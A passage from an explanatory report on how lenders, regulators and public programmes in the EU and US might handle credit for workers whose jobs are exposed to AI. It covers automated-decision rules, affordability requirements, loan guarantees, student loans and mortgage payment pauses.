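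A bank cannot avoid these limits just by having an employee approve whatever a credit score implies. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

Human review would most help applicants whom a model has put in the wrong group. If a German lender's software refused a claims handler because of her job title, she could explain that she handled disputed injury claims, and the reviewer might approve her. A colleague whose job really was about to disappear could also ask for a review, but the reviewer would have good reason to agree with the software.

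European discrimination law is also a little more open-ended than American law. EU consumer credit rules refer to the grounds of discrimination listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The list includes property and social origin, and it is not exhaustive. But lenders may justify different terms with objective criteria, and a well-tested income forecast might qualify.

### When the law requires a refusal

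Some consumer protection laws would make it harder to lend to people with poor prospects. Under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a lender may grant credit only if its assessment shows that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. EU mortgage rules contain a similar requirement. If a lender had convincing evidence that a borrower would lose most of her income and had no other way to repay, it would have to refuse the loan under these rules.

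American mortgage lenders must make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower can repay. Under the official commentary, they are not at fault if the borrower later loses her job and they could not reasonably have foreseen it from her application or the records they used. Cautious lenders could therefore have a reason not to buy forecasts of how exposed a borrower's job is to AI, since having one on file might make it harder to claim that a job loss was unforeseeable. Regulators' guidance on borrowers without permission to work had already pushed lenders towards considering future earnings.

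A legislature could ban lenders from using forecasts about occupations, which would help most if the forecasts were poor. If they were good, lenders would have to cover more defaults by charging everyone higher rates or asking for larger deposits, and some might stop making long loans.

### Who would pay to keep credit open

Public support could keep loans available where private lenders expected to lose money. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in September 2026 that AI had not yet materially affected the labour market but that governments and businesses should prepare for job losses (Campbell 2026, *Barr*). Few, if any, detailed proposals for dealing with such losses are about household credit, so the best guide is how governments already support lending for other reasons.

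Under a loan guarantee, a public agency pays the lender when a borrower defaults. Suppose an agency fully guarantees loans of $10,000 each to 1,000 claims handlers. If 5% default and repay nothing, the agency can cover the $500,000 loss by charging each borrower a $500 premium. If AI raises defaults to 40%, the loss is $4 million. The agency would have to raise the premium to $4,000, which would make the loans useless to many people, or keep it at $500 and leave taxpayers to pay the remaining $3.5 million.

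The FHA, which once shut out most Black borrowers, pays its guarantees from a fund of borrowers' premiums, and the Treasury covers any shortfall, as it did in 2013 with about $1.7 billion. But the FHA also requires that a borrower's income be likely to continue for at least three years, so its guarantee might not help someone whose employer has announced that her job will end.

A full guarantee would also leave the lender with little reason to turn down applicants with no realistic chance of repaying. The government could guarantee only part of each loan, so that the lender would still lose money on a default, but then the lender might still refuse the claims handler.

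If their regulator told them to ignore AI exposure, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could spread the losses among other borrowers through their guarantee fees. If two in every 100 borrowers defaulted and each default cost $50,000, the other 98 would each have to pay about $1,020. If a third of borrowers defaulted, the rest would each have to pay almost $25,000. Private mortgage insurers and some investors would absorb part of the loss, but taxpayers would probably have to cover much of what remained. The government took control of both companies in 2008 and put in about $190 billion. They eventually paid back more than that, partly because house prices and employment recovered, which might not happen after permanent job losses.

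A legal duty to serve an area puts the cost of keeping credit open on banks. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, American examiners grade how well banks meet the credit needs of the places where they operate, including poorer neighbourhoods. A bad grade can hinder a merger, which could discourage a bank from abandoning a town that depended on one insurance company. If incomes there did not recover, the bank's shareholders would bear the losses, or its other customers would through higher prices. But the Act calls for lending only as far as it is safe for the bank, so a bank could still refuse loans it expected to fail. The Act also does not cover credit unions or the non-bank companies that now make most American mortgages.

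A public lender can ignore a borrower's prospects. The US Department of Education lends to most undergraduates without checking their credit or predicting what they will earn. Under a repayment plan that began in July 2026 for new borrowers, payments depend on income. A single graduate without children who earned $6,000 a month would pay 7%, or $420. If her pay fell to $3,500, she would pay 4%, or $140. The department cancels any debt left after 30 years, so taxpayers bear the loss if her income never recovers.

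Even the federal government has begun to consider graduates' earnings when it lends to students. A 2025 law will end federal loans for undergraduate courses whose former students repeatedly earn less than workers who only finished high school. A course in claims handling could lose access to these loans if AI reduced pay in that field. Because the test uses past earnings, students could keep borrowing for the course for several years after the work had started to disappear.

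Payment pauses help people who already have loans. In 2020, Americans with federally backed mortgages gained the right to pause their payments for up to a year and make up the missed payments later. Italy has a permanent fund for homeowners in difficulty, including those who lose their jobs. They can suspend mortgage payments for up to 18 months, and the fund pays half the interest that builds up in that time.

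A pause in mortgage payments would give the claims handler time to find work or sell her home before she missed a payment. A year's pause on a thirty-year mortgage of $250,000 at 7.2% would postpone about $20,400. If she found a job at $3,500 a month, her regular payment of $1,697 would take 48% of her pay, before she made up any of the postponed payments. If she could not afford that, she would lose the home, and the lender or its insurer would bear any loss remaining after the sale.
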